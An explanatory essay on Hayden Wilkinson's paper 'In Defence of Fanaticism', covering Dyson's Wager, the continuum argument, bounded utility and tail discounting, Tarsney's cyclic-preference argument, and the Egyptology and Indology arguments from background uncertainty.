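# Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism" and its continuum argument

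## What does Wilkinson mean by fanaticism, and why is it usually rejected?

In ethics and decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a modest good for sure if the outcome is good enough. Most philosophers who discuss the view think it is false, and many of them consider it a flaw in any theory that implies it. Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2020) gives four arguments for the view without assuming expected value theory, the theory of risk from which people usually derive it.

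### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson starts with a donor who has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One hands out bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one death with the money. (The certainty is a simplification, but the amount is roughly realistic. The charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of preventing a young child's death at about $3,710 in 2019.) The other charity pays for research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that Wilkinson describes as ubiquitous in the far future of the universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson, after whom the case is named, suggested that such computing might go on forever if the universe has the right structure. It could then run infinitely many blissful lives. The universe probably does not have that structure, and the donor's $2,000 would probably make no difference if it did, but the probability that the donation would bring about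 those lives is not zero. Wilkinson lets it be as low as 1 in 10^100, where 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Decision theorists would call each donation a lottery, meaning an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The bednets are a lottery with a single outcome. Under expected value theory, one lottery is better than another exactly when its probability-weighted sum of value is greater. If each life counts as one unit, the bednets have an expected value of 1, and research that might create N blissful lives has an expected value of N divided by 10^100. The research is therefore better once N passes 10^100, and with infinitely many lives at stake it is better at any probability above zero. If $2,000 of bednets saved a billion people, the threshold for N would be a billion times higher, but infinitely many lives would still exceed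 it.

So the donor ought to let someone die to fund research that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition.

The verdict also depends on a theory of which outcomes are better. Wilkinson uses totalism, which ranks outcomes by the total value of all the lives they contain, without upper limit. But he thinks almost any plausible ranking gives fanatical verdicts when combined with expected value theory. Someone who ranks outcomes by the average value of lives, for instance, faces a similar wager in which the prize is a blissful life long enough to raise the average above any finite level.

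### The definition

Dyson's Wager is one case. The general thesis, which Wilkinson writes with a capital letter, compares two lotteries:

- **Safe lottery:** value v for certain.
- **Risky lottery:** value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.

Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε > 0 and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that a lottery with probability ε of V, and value 0 otherwise, is better than a certainty of v.

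The fanatic can choose the prize V after being given the chance ε and the sure good v, however small ε is and however large v is. Fanaticism therefore doesn't claim that one prize is worth taking at every probability. Under expected value theory no finite prize could be, since a chance ε of V is no longer better than a sure v once ε falls to v/V. To deny Fanaticism, a critic needs only one pair of ε and v for which no V is enough. The critic need not claim that the safe lottery is better, because Wilkinson allows for lotteries that can't be ranked against each other.

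V is finite, so it is no use replying that infinite value is impossible or that infinity makes trouble for everybody.

The claim also has to hold on every cardinal scale. A cardinal scale records how large the differences between outcomes are, but its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose three worlds contain ten billion good lives, ten billion and one, and ten billion plus V. Subtracting ten billion from each gives them values of 0, 1 and V. The outcome with value 0 in the risky lottery can therefore be a flourishing world or a world full of suffering, and Fanaticism applies in both cases as long as the differences have the right proportions. Wilkinson concedes that this makes it quite a strong claim.

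Fanaticism is still much weaker than expected value theory. If value has no upper limit, expected value theory implies Fanaticism, because we can choose any V above v/ε. But Fanaticism does not imply expected value theory. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by the expected square root of value, and consider only outcomes with totals of zero or more. This person is cautious, and prefers 1 unit for sure to an even chance of 3, even though the gamble has the higher expected value. But because the square root grows without limit, they will prefer the gamble whenever V is above v/ε², so they are a fanatic too. An argument for Fanaticism can thus leave open how much risk aversion is reasonable, which is why Wilkinson hopes to persuade people who have already given up expected value theory.

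Earlier philosophers used "fanaticism" slightly differently from Wilkinson. In *Infinite ethics* (2011), Bostrom tested a rule for agents who think the world may contain infinite value. They first maximise the probability of infinite good minus the probability of infinite bad, and look at finite values only to break ties. Any improvement in that difference would then justify any finite sacrifice, even the destruction of a million human species. Bostrom called this the fanaticism problem. He saw a milder version in finite cases, where a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe outweighs everything else if enough people are at stake. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, also reserved "Fanaticism" for infinite values, and used "Recklessness" for a claim closer to Wilkinson's. More recently, Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* uses Wilkinson's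 finite version as the kind of fanaticism a moderate decision theory should avoid.

### Back to the infinite prize

Because the definition of Fanaticism covers only finite prizes, Wilkinson needs two further principles, transitivity and Stochastic Dominance, to derive the verdict in Dyson's Wager. By transitivity, if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. By Stochastic Dominance, one lottery is at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and better if it is also more likely to reach some level. A very cautious person can accept Stochastic Dominance, because it doesn't rank two lotteries when each is more likely than the other to reach some level of value.

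Let v be 1, the value of the life that the bednets save, and let V be large enough for Fanaticism to apply. By Fanaticism, the risky lottery is then better than the safe one. A third lottery offers infinitely many blissful lives at the same probability ε. It has the same chance as the risky lottery of reaching any level of value above 0 and up to V, and it also has probability ε of exceeding V, which the risky lottery cannot do. By Stochastic Dominance, the infinite lottery is therefore better than the risky one, and by transitivity it is also better than the safe one.

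Anyone who chooses the bednets must therefore reject either Fanaticism or one of the two principles. The converse doesn't hold, because a person could reject Fanaticism for finite prizes and still think infinite ones worth any risk, though I doubt many would find that combination attractive.

### Three objections and Wilkinson's replies

Fanaticism has few defenders. Wilkinson names Blaise Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek, and notes that they mostly accept fanatical verdicts because expected value theory implies them. Bradley Monton and, in the eighteenth century, d'Alembert and Buffon proposed ignoring outcomes whose probability is small enough. Many economists, including Kenneth Arrow, favour bounded utility, which scores outcomes for risky choices so that added value counts for less and the score never exceeds a ceiling. Before arguing for Fanaticism, Wilkinson tries to weaken the reasons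 people give for wanting to avoid it in these ways.

The most persuasive of these objections is probably that Fanaticism is too hard to believe. Wilkinson replies that people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many respondents rated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people intuitively treat 1% as zero, he concludes, their intuitions against fanatical verdicts deserve little weight.

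I think this reply shows only that the intuition against fanaticism is not strong enough to rule it out before considering the arguments, which is less than Wilkinson wants. In the experiments, people overlook a probability, and most would correct themselves once someone pointed it out. A donor who balks at Dyson's Wager knows the probability, can do the multiplication, and still balks. Some of the biases Wilkinson lists would also make long shots look too attractive. He notes, for example, that people often radically overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind. His own arguments also rely on intuitions about which risky options are better, so he cannot discount all such intuitions.

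The objection from tolerance comes from Nicholas Smith. Real agents have limited time and computing power and cannot assign perfectly precise probabilities, so any decision norm must allow them a margin of error. Everyone accepts the norm that an agent may ignore outcomes with probability 0. With a margin of error, that norm also lets the agent ignore outcomes with a probability below some small ε. Buffon wanted one fixed threshold for all lotteries, which is incompatible with Fanaticism. Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies with the lottery and, where there are finitely many outcomes, is lower than the probability of the least likely one. This version is compatible with Fanaticism.

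Wilkinson argues against the fixed threshold by applying tolerance to its own results. If an agent may ignore outcomes with probability below ε, that permission is itself a norm and needs a margin, so the agent may also ignore outcomes with probability below 2ε. The same reasoning extends the permission to 3ε, then 4ε, and eventually to every outcome. A similar problem arises for ordinary preferences. If a 0.1 chance of some prize is better than a small sure gain, tolerance permits taking the same prize at 0.1 − ε, then at 0.1 − 2ε, and so on down to gambles that even expected value theory would forbid.

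Smith's defenders could answer that a margin of error applies only once. An engineer who allows a millimetre of error on a part does not then allow another millimetre on top of it. But then the agent has to tell probabilities just below ε from those just above it, and the objection assumes that agents cannot be that precise. So Wilkinson's reply looks right to me, but it removes only one reason for a fixed threshold, and someone could still keep the threshold for other reasons.

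A standard argument for maximising expected value appeals to the long run. If someone takes the same gamble many times, independently, then by the law of large numbers their average winnings will almost certainly approach its expected value. Monton objects that we live only once, and briefly, so nobody will face enough one-in-a-billion gambles for their average winnings to be reliably close to the expected value.

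Wilkinson grants that this objection has force when people choose for their own sake. In moral choices, he replies, what matters is how the world goes, which depends on the decisions of countless agents. If they all maximise expected value, even fanatical gambles eventually succeed.

This is the weakest of the three replies. At 1 in 10^100, even 10^50 independent attempts would leave the chance of a single success at about 1 in 10^50. Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers. That would be enough attempts, but it brings back Bostrom's problem that a finite gain does not change an infinite total. The attempts also aren't independent, because everyone who takes Dyson's Wager is betting on the same fact about the structure of the universe, and if the fact is against them they all lose together. Wilkinson says his comments are not decisive,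 and he doesn't need them to be, because Monton's point undercuts the argument for expected value theory from long-run averages, and the case for Fanaticism doesn't depend on that argument.

### The paper's versions and its use in the longtermism debate

The paper came out in September 2020 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, and the journal *Ethics* published it in January 2022. An early version, which Wilkinson introduced in the forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, used a different definition of fanaticism, on which we are "rationally required to choose" the risky lottery when V is large enough. Some of its arguments also differed, including one, later dropped, that assumed we can put at least some value on every lottery.

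By the January 2021 draft of *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson's thesis was about which lottery is better, and his four arguments were the ones in the published text. The change of definition matters because someone who thinks morality sometimes permits the worse option can accept the later thesis and keep buying bednets. The tolerance objection, which concludes that we may ignore small probabilities, also applies more directly to the earlier wording. Between the draft and the journal version, Wilkinson mainly added replies on tolerance and mortality, since the draft had answered only the objection from intuition. He also dropped a remark that, as far as he knew, no serious decision theory violates Stochastic Dominance.

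Defenders of longtermism soon drew on Wilkinson's paper. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future matter most when we evaluate what to do today. Many attempts to influence the far future are unlikely to succeed, so the view is open to the charge of fanaticism. According to the forum post *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the strongest objections to their view, and respond in part by citing Wilkinson and allowing that fanaticism may be correct. In the institute's own *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, Harris says its arguments also strengthen the case for lobbying against nuclear weapons, which has only a tiny probability of preventing the worst wars, provided the possible impact is large enough.

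Fanaticism guarantees that some prize is large enough for any given probability, but it doesn't specify how large that prize must be or whether any real project offers it. For a one-in-a-million chance, expected value theory requires a prize worth more than a million times the sure good. The cautious fanatic, who weighs prizes by the square root of their value, requires one worth more than a trillion times the sure good.

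## How do small trade-offs lead to fanaticism, and where can the chain be broken?

Wilkinson's first argument for Fanaticism moves from certainty to a tiny probability in many small steps. Each step slightly lowers the probability of winning but offers a much larger prize, and each trade looks good on its own. Wilkinson credits the argument to Beckstead, and Thomas said in a talk titled *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the main ideas were really Beckstead's. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in their paper of the same title, present the argument as a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it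 works is below 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

### From small trades to Fanaticism

Wilkinson's version needs only transitivity and a principle about single trades:

- **Minimal Trade-Offs:** there is some number r below 1 such that, for any prize v and any probability p, there is some multiple r* for which a chance r × p of r* × v is better than a chance p of v. (Both lotteries give 0 otherwise.)

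Some fixed proportional cut in the probability of success is always worth accepting if the prize grows enough. The text in *Ethics* reverses the two lotteries, making the likelier one better, but the argument requires the version above.

Suppose r = 0.99 and the chain starts with v for certain. By Minimal Trade-Offs, some larger prize at probability 0.99 is better. Some still larger prize at probability 0.9801 is better than that, and so on, although the multiple r* may differ from trade to trade. After 1,375 trades the probability is just below one in a million, and by transitivity the last lottery is better than v for certain. Reaching the probability in Dyson's Wager, 1 in 10^100, takes about 23,000 trades, or about 230 million if each trade cuts the probability by one part in a million, as in Wilkinson's own example.

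Fanaticism concerns a probability of exactly ε, but the chain usually ends slightly below it. If ε is one in a million, the 1,375th trade leaves a probability of about 0.996 in a million. Stochastic Dominance is needed only for the final step from this probability up to ε, where it implies that the same prize at a slightly higher probability is better still.

The argument needs the same r at every step. Suppose we assumed only that, for every lottery, a large enough increase in the prize could make up for some cut in the probability. The cuts might then shrink, with the first removing 1/4 of the probability, the second 1/9 of what is left, the third 1/16, and so on. The probability would fall from 1 to 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and 3/5, and after n cuts it would be (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which is always above 1/2. The chain could continue forever, with every trade an improvement, and never come close to a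 tiny probability.

Beckstead and Thomas avoid the problem differently. They let the size of a "slight" decrease vary, but require that all probabilities within some small range on either side of any positive probability count as close to it. A series that approaches 1/2 can then step to exactly 1/2, and from there to a lower probability.

### Ways to break the chain

One way to break the chain is to deny that "better than" is transitive, as Larry Temkin does. Wilkinson answers that the most compelling arguments against transitivity assume several distinct kinds of moral value, whereas totalism recognises only one. Similarly, Beckstead and Thomas argue that the best-known chains, which trade the quality of a life against its length, could contain an unnoticed threshold because the structure of well-being is obscure. Probability, by contrast, is an ordinary numerical scale with no natural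 line between high and low.

Someone who accepts every trade can still avoid fanaticism by rejecting transitivity. The weaker way to do this is to decline to rank the last lottery against the first. The stronger way is to say that the first is better than the last, which makes their preferences circular.

The other exit is to deny Minimal Trade-Offs, and bounded utility does this. Suppose we score a prize of x units as

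u(x) = x/(x + 1)

and rank lotteries by their expected score. One unit scores 0.5, 99 units score 0.99, and no prize ever reaches 1. Once a prize scores above 0.99, no larger prize can offset a 1% cut in its probability, because the new lottery scores less than 0.99 of the old probability however large the prize is.

Suppose the devil multiplies the prize by ten at each trade and cuts the probability by 1%:

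| Lottery | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 0.5000 |
| 10 with probability 0.99 | 0.9000 |
| 100 with probability 0.9801 | 0.9704 |
| Any prize with probability 0.9703 | Below 0.9703 |

Someone who uses u takes the first two trades and refuses the third, whatever the devil puts on the ticket.

Another way to deny Minimal Trade-Offs is to ignore small probabilities. Barrett lists thresholds proposed by Buffon (1 in 10,000), Condorcet (1 in 144,768) and Monton (1 in two quadrillion). Simply ignoring every outcome below the threshold doesn't work, because a fifty-fifty chance of ten happy years covers many slightly different decades, each of which may be too unlikely to count, and the rule could then ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore formulate tail discounting, which ignores a lottery's best and worst outcomes, up to a small total probability at each end, except to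 break ties. Under this rule, the devil's offers stop being attractive once the chance of winning is small enough to be ignored.

Ordinary caution about risk is not enough to avoid fanaticism. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory, a cautious agent gives a small chance of a large prize less weight than its probability. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that if utility is unbounded, a large enough prize makes up for any positive weight, so the agent avoids fanaticism only if the weight is zero or close to it.

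For any threshold, one can ask why it shouldn't be slightly lower. Barrett replies that the threshold should be vague, which makes the continuum argument a sorites paradox, like the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. We know that such reasoning goes wrong somewhere, even though philosophers disagree about where. On this view, a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize is better as long as both probabilities are clearly big enough to matter, and no individual trade looks like the one that crosses the threshold.

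Vagueness does explain why the chain is so persuasive, but it may not make the boundary acceptable. There is still a range of probabilities in which no prize may be able to make up for a slight decrease, and calling the range vague doesn't explain why the size of the prize should stop mattering there.

Wilkinson finds no obvious problem with denying Minimal Trade-Offs except that it is counterintuitive, and he allows that some readers will think this "a small price to pay" for avoiding Fanaticism.

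Beckstead and Thomas try to show that rejecting a small trade-off is harder to defend than it seems. Suppose a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives, and someone holds that no number of lives at probability 0.099 would be better. Now suppose a winning ticket instead has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is surely an improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. If every change is an improvement, then by transitivity the final raffle is better than the original, which is what the person denied.

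So they must object to one of the changes. Someone who uses u, with one life as one unit, objects to the sixth. That change brings a 9.9% chance of saving 900 million more lives and a 0.1% chance of saving one life fewer, and under u the possible loss outweighs the possible gain.

### Wilkinson's dilemma

Wilkinson has his own way of raising the price. Anyone who rejects Fanaticism, he argues, must either give up a principle about scale or accept a sharp break between two almost equal probabilities. The principle is:

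- **Scale Independence:** if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every value in both by the same positive number.

Someone could reasonably violate this principle with money, since their first dollar may be worth more to them than their hundredth. But Wilkinson applies it to moral value, and under totalism an extra life adds the same amount of value however many lives there already are. The cautious fanatic's square-root scoring satisfies the principle, since doubling every prize multiplies every score by the same number.

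Under the function u, multiplying all the prizes by the same amount can reverse a ranking. A 0.9 chance of 2 ranks above 1 for certain, with expected utilities of 0.60 and 0.50. But if both prizes are multiplied by 100, the certain prize ranks higher, at 0.990 to 0.896. Barrett gives a case where this looks especially bad. The options are to save 1,000 lives for certain through a charity, or to fund research with a 0.9 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. Under u, saving the 1,000 lives ranks higher, even though the research would probably succeed.

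A defender of bounded utility could improve the verdicts in ordinary cases by moving the ceiling further away, say by using x/(x + 10^30), but this makes the verdicts on long shots worse. The research then wins easily, but a 1 in 10^18 chance of a large enough prize now beats half a trillion lives for certain, which most opponents of fanaticism would also reject.

Wilkinson also argues that violating Scale Independence is incoherent in a deeper way. The unit of value is arbitrary, so the values 1 and 2 could just as well be 100 and 200. He concludes that a theory of risk that treats small and large numbers differently must rely on facts about value that totalism does not supply. This doesn't quite follow, because relabelling the same lives is different from adding more lives. A defender of u can fix the unit at one life and apply the formula consistently. They must still explain why caution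 should start at around 100 lives and not at a trillion, and nothing in totalism explains this. That makes the theory arbitrary, which is a real flaw but a less serious one than incoherence.

Suppose someone rejects Fanaticism but keeps Scale Independence. For some probability ε and value v, they hold that no prize at probability ε is better than v for certain. If a chance ε of some prize V were better than a smaller sure good, such as v/10, then by Scale Independence we could multiply both values by ten, and a chance ε of 10V would be better than v for certain, which they deny. So they must say that no prize at probability ε is better than any sure good, however trivial.

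Now suppose we line up evenly spaced probabilities from ε to 1, as close together as we like. There must be two neighbours, p and a slightly higher q, such that no prize at p is better than any positive prize at q, however small. Otherwise every pair of neighbours would allow some trade, and Scale Independence would let us resize the trades so that each began where the last one ended, forming a chain from certainty down to ε.

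Wilkinson illustrates the break with four lotteries, each of which gives 0 if the prize does not materialise:

| Lottery | Prize | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | 1 |
| L1 | 10^(10^10) | p |
| L2 | a minute positive value | q |
| L3 | 10^(10^10) | q |

L3 is better than L1 only because its probability is slightly higher, and L2 is better than L0 only because its value is slightly higher. Yet L1, with its astronomical prize, is not better than L2. So, starting from L3, losing nearly the whole prize is no worse than losing a tiny amount of probability. Wilkinson finds this as absurd as violating Scale Independence.

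Theories that ignore small probabilities break the chain at a threshold. Under tail discounting, as Beckstead and Thomas note, 10^80 lives at a probability just under the threshold are no better than one life at a probability just over it. The threshold also doesn't exclude every long shot. If it is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough good can still outweigh any sure good. Smith's point about imprecise probabilities makes the break a practical problem too.

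A critic could say that fanatics have the same problem at zero, since raising the probability of a vast prize from zero to almost zero can greatly change how they value a lottery. Wilkinson replies that the fanatic's sensitivity is less troubling because going from impossible to possible is a change of kind, while going from p to q is only a change of degree. He adds that even someone who dislikes both kinds of sensitivity gains little by rejecting Fanaticism.

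Wilkinson puts this reply in a footnote, but it is more important than that placement suggests. In Beckstead and Thomas's version of tail discounting, a prize has almost no weight at the threshold, and its weight then rises linearly with its probability. Just above the threshold, the theory therefore behaves much as expected value theory does just above zero. The choice between them depends on whether it is reasonable to treat a positive probability as if it were zero. Wilkinson's answer is plausible, but it rests on intuition.

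### Tarsney's circle

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real long shots rarely involve a choice between a tiny chance and a certainty. For example, a voter's candidate might already have a 50% chance of winning, which one vote would raise very slightly. The voter could instead stay home and watch an hour of television, which would improve the evening whoever won. Someone who wants to resist fanaticism in practice needs a principle that covers this case as well.

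Tarsney formulates one and calls it General Anti-Fanaticism. It holds that rationality requires us to accept some improvement and some probability p with the following property: making every possible outcome better by that improvement is always preferable to shifting a probability of p or less from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are. He then shows that this conflicts with three weak premises:

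- **Acyclicity:** preferences never run in a circle.
- **Minimal dominance:** a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse outcome for certain.
- **No best or worst outcome:** any outcome could be at least slightly better, and any could be slightly worse.

For the proof, choose n large enough that 1/n is no more than p, and imagine n equally likely states of the world. With n = 4, the options look like this, where each number counts how many times the improvement has been applied to some starting outcome:

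| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds one improvement in every state and then takes five away from a single state. The anti-fanatic approves of every step, since it accepts a 1/4 chance of a big loss in return for a sure gain. But P4 gives four improvements for certain where P0 gave five, so by minimal dominance P0 is preferable to P4, and the preferences form a cycle. With a smaller p, the cycle still forms but takes more steps. Someone who ignores differences in probability below 10^-15 would need at least 10^15 steps to complete a cycle. Tarsney grants that this makes the problem less severe but still thinks that giving up acyclicity is a serious drawback.

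Bounded utility and tail discounting both avoid circular rankings, so neither can satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism while the other two premises hold. If the chance of human extinction is 50%, a tiny reduction in it is worth about as much under tail discounting as under expected value theory. Under bounded utility, a sure benefit adds little value if the world is probably already close to the upper bound, so a tiny cut in a small extinction risk can outweigh it. People who adopt these theories to avoid fanatical verdicts will therefore avoid fewer of them than they might expect.

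None of this establishes Fanaticism. If we replace acyclicity with transitivity and also assume completeness (that any two options can be ranked), then at least one step down the table must be a mistake. So for every improvement and every p, there is some case in which raising the probability of a better outcome by p or less is preferable to the sure improvement. But we can't tell from the argument which case that is, and it may be one where the better outcome was already likely, whereas Fanaticism concerns a prize that has no chance of occurring unless we take the gamble. Bounded utility satisfies this weaker conclusion but violates Fanaticism.

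Tarsney is inclined to reject completeness anyway. He suggests that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should leave some options unranked and let their earlier choices constrain their later ones. Such a person could move from P0 to P3 one step at a time and then refuse P4, because they already prefer P0 to P4. Wilkinson's dilemma would still apply to them, since it requires only that L1 is not better than L2. But if they cannot rank L1 against L2, they need not say that a tiny amount of probability matters as much as an enormous prize.

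## Why would rejecting fanaticism make choices depend on ancient Egypt?

Wilkinson's last two arguments for Fanaticism concern events that a choice cannot affect. They build on an old objection to the average view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would score 60 on some welfare scale. On the average view, the child makes the world better if the average over the rest of history is 59, but worse if it is 61. That average includes the ancient Egyptians, so the couple may have to find out how well the Egyptians lived before deciding. Jefferson McMahan raised this objection in 1981, although philosophers often credit it to Derek Parfit, who discussed it in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984.

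Totalism avoids the problem because the child adds 60 units to the total whatever happened in ancient Egypt. But Wilkinson argues that totalists who reject Fanaticism face a version of the same objection when they compare risky options.

### When the value of the past is known

A totalist values whole histories, so the value of ancient Egypt is part of every outcome of every lottery. To keep it from affecting present choices, we need a further principle:

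- **Background Independence:** if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same certain amount of value to every outcome of both.

Bounded utility generally violates this principle. One example uses the scoring function from the continuum argument, u(x) = x/(x + 1), to compare 10 units for certain with an even chance of 30 or nothing. The table gives the expected scores for different amounts that past events might add to every outcome.

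| Value of past events | 10 for certain | Even chance of 30 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.484 |
| 29 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.99099 | 0.99123 |

With no past value, the sure thing wins easily. With 100 units of past value the gamble wins, and the two options tie at exactly 29. The larger the past value, the smaller the stakes are relative to it, and over a short enough stretch the curve of u is nearly a straight line. Someone who uses u is therefore cautious when the past contained little value and close to risk-neutral when it contained a lot. Once the past contributes more than 109 units, even a 1% chance of 1,000 units beats 1 unit for certain.

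So this person can't choose between the options without estimating how much happiness and suffering there was in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds this absurd. He adds that we often have no idea what the remote past was like, so a theory that depends on it gives us little guidance.

A theory can accept Fanaticism and still have this problem. The cautious fanatic's square-root scoring ranks 1 unit for certain above an even chance of 3 units, but adding 100 units to every outcome reverses the ranking, with an expected score of 10.07 for the gamble and 10.05 for the certain option. The objection applies to letting caution depend on the total, which many theories do, whether or not they are fanatical.

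### When the value of the past is uncertain

Some ways of rejecting Fanaticism do satisfy Background Independence. Tail discounting is one, because adding 100 units to every outcome in both lotteries leaves the same tails to ignore.

Wilkinson argues against these theories using uncertainty about the past. Let B be the unknown value of everything the choice does not affect, and suppose that B is independent of how the choice turns out. A totalist choosing between the safe and risky lotteries is then choosing between the safe lottery plus B and the risky lottery plus B. For some B, the risky lottery plus B stochastically dominates the safe lottery plus B.

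To see when this happens, pick any target t for the total. Sometimes B reaches t by itself, and then both options reach it. The sure good v makes the difference only if B falls short of t by no more than v. The prize V makes the difference only if B falls short by no more than V and the gamble also pays off, which has probability ε. The risky lottery plus B is therefore at least as likely to reach t whenever

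ε × P(t − V ≤ B < t) ≥ P(t − v ≤ B < t)

and it dominates if this holds for every t, with a strict inequality for at least one.

Suppose v is 1, ε is 0.01 and V is 1,000, so the choice is between 1 unit for certain and a 1% chance of 1,000 units. Someone who ignores the top and bottom 2% of outcomes ignores the prize and takes the 1 unit. Stochastic Dominance doesn't rank these two lotteries on their own, because the safe one is more likely to yield at least 1 unit and only the risky one can yield 1,000.

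Now let B follow a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 100. This is a bell-shaped curve with half of its probability between −100 and 100 and the rest in very long tails. For a target of 0, B falls short by no more than 1 unit with probability 0.318%. It falls short by no more than 1,000 units with probability 46.8%, and 1% of that is 0.468%. B reaches 0 without help half the time, so the chances are 50.32% with the safe lottery and 50.47% with the risky one. The risky lottery also does better at other targets:

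| Total of at least | Risky lottery plus B | Safe lottery plus B |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 96.84% | 96.83% |
| 0 | 50.47% | 50.32% |
| 500 | 7.16% | 6.30% |
| 1,000 | 3.64% | 3.18% |

The inequality holds at every target between and beyond these, so the risky lottery plus B dominates. (One passage in the *Ethics* text names the safe lottery plus B as the dominant one, but this is a slip. The argument requires the opposite, and the later paper Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, has it the right way round.)

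Adding the same noise, B, to both options can settle a comparison that was open without it. Before we add B, the safe lottery is 99 percentage points more likely to reach any target between 0 and 1, while the risky lottery is 1 point more likely to reach any target from just above 1 up to 1,000. Adding B spreads both advantages across hundreds of units. Because the safe lottery's advantage covers such a narrow range, spreading it out makes it so small that the risky lottery's advantage outweighs it at every target.

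Blurring does not change the net size of the two advantages. The first is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the second is 0.01 × 999 = 9.99, so the risky lottery is ahead by 9 units, which is the difference in their expected values. Background uncertainty can therefore never make the lottery with the lower expected value dominant.

### What B has to look like

The Cauchy distribution has no expected value. The chance of a result above x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x, so ever larger values keep contributing to the average and the sum never settles. The usual form of expected value theory therefore can't compare the two totals in the example, though Stochastic Dominance can.

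The argument works without this oddity. Wilkinson notes in the later paper that it also works with a Laplace distribution, which has exponentially shrinking tails and an ordinary expected value.

B does need to be wide enough. Wilkinson gives v/ε, here 100, as a sufficient scale for a Cauchy distribution. With a scale of 50, the safe lottery is more likely to reach a total of 0, by 50.64% to 50.48%, and neither option dominates. The prize also has to be large enough. At a scale of 100, a prize of 150 is just too small, even though its expected value of 1.5 is greater than the sure 1. This doesn't hurt the argument, because the fanatic can make the prize as large as necessary.

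A more serious limitation is that the argument requires B to have no worst possible value. If the past could not have been worse than some amount m, the safe lottery plus B would be certain to be worth at least m + v. The risky lottery plus B might fall below that, so it would not dominate. This is a problem for the Egypt example, because a limited number of people lived there for a limited time. Wilkinson concedes that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out the distributions that cause trouble, and that this makes the objection less devastating than the one about a known past. But he still finds it absurd for our beliefs about Egypt to matter at all. The argument is stronger if B includes distant galaxies, where nobody can set a firm limit on how much suffering there is.

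Suppose someone rejects Fanaticism for some ε and v. If they accept Background Independence, they must call the risky lottery no better whenever they know the value of ancient Egypt. But if they also accept Stochastic Dominance, they must call it better when their uncertainty about that value has the right shape. Their ranking then depends on how unsure they are about events that their choice doesn't affect.

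They could try to avoid this by ignoring B and looking only at the difference their choice makes. They could then always prefer adding 1 unit for certain to a 1% chance of adding 1,000 units, whatever happened in Egypt. But in the example they would choose an option that is less likely to reach any given level of total value. That is hard for a totalist to defend, since totalists say the total is what matters. Someone who thinks morality is partly about what each person achieves might accept this result.

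Rejecting totalism doesn't help much either. For the average view, Wilkinson replaces ancient Egypt with a gift of uncertain value that everyone in the world will receive whichever option we choose. The gift raises the average by the same unknown amount under both options, so B can stand for its value and the same argument applies.

### The Indology objection

Research can sometimes reduce uncertainty about the past, and Wilkinson thinks this makes matters worse for the anti-fanatic. His example is the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. It covered a larger area than Egypt or Mesopotamia, but archaeologists know much less about it, so there is probably plenty left to learn through Indology, the study of India's history and culture.

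Let B now be the value of everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, with the same Cauchy distribution as before. Imagine also that many years of research would reveal that value exactly. The objection then goes as follows:

1. Before any research, the risky lottery plus B dominates the safe lottery plus B, so the anti-fanatic must call the risky option better.
2. The research would replace B with a known amount b. If b were −300, for example, the choice would be between −299 for certain and a 1% chance of 700, with −300 otherwise.
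3. By Background Independence, the anti-fanatic must then rank the options as they would if b were 0, and so call the risky one no better.
4. The same holds for every other value of b, so they know what they will conclude before they start digging.

Yet for now they must judge the risky option better, even though they know they would change their minds whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this even more absurd than letting the choice depend on ancient Egypt.

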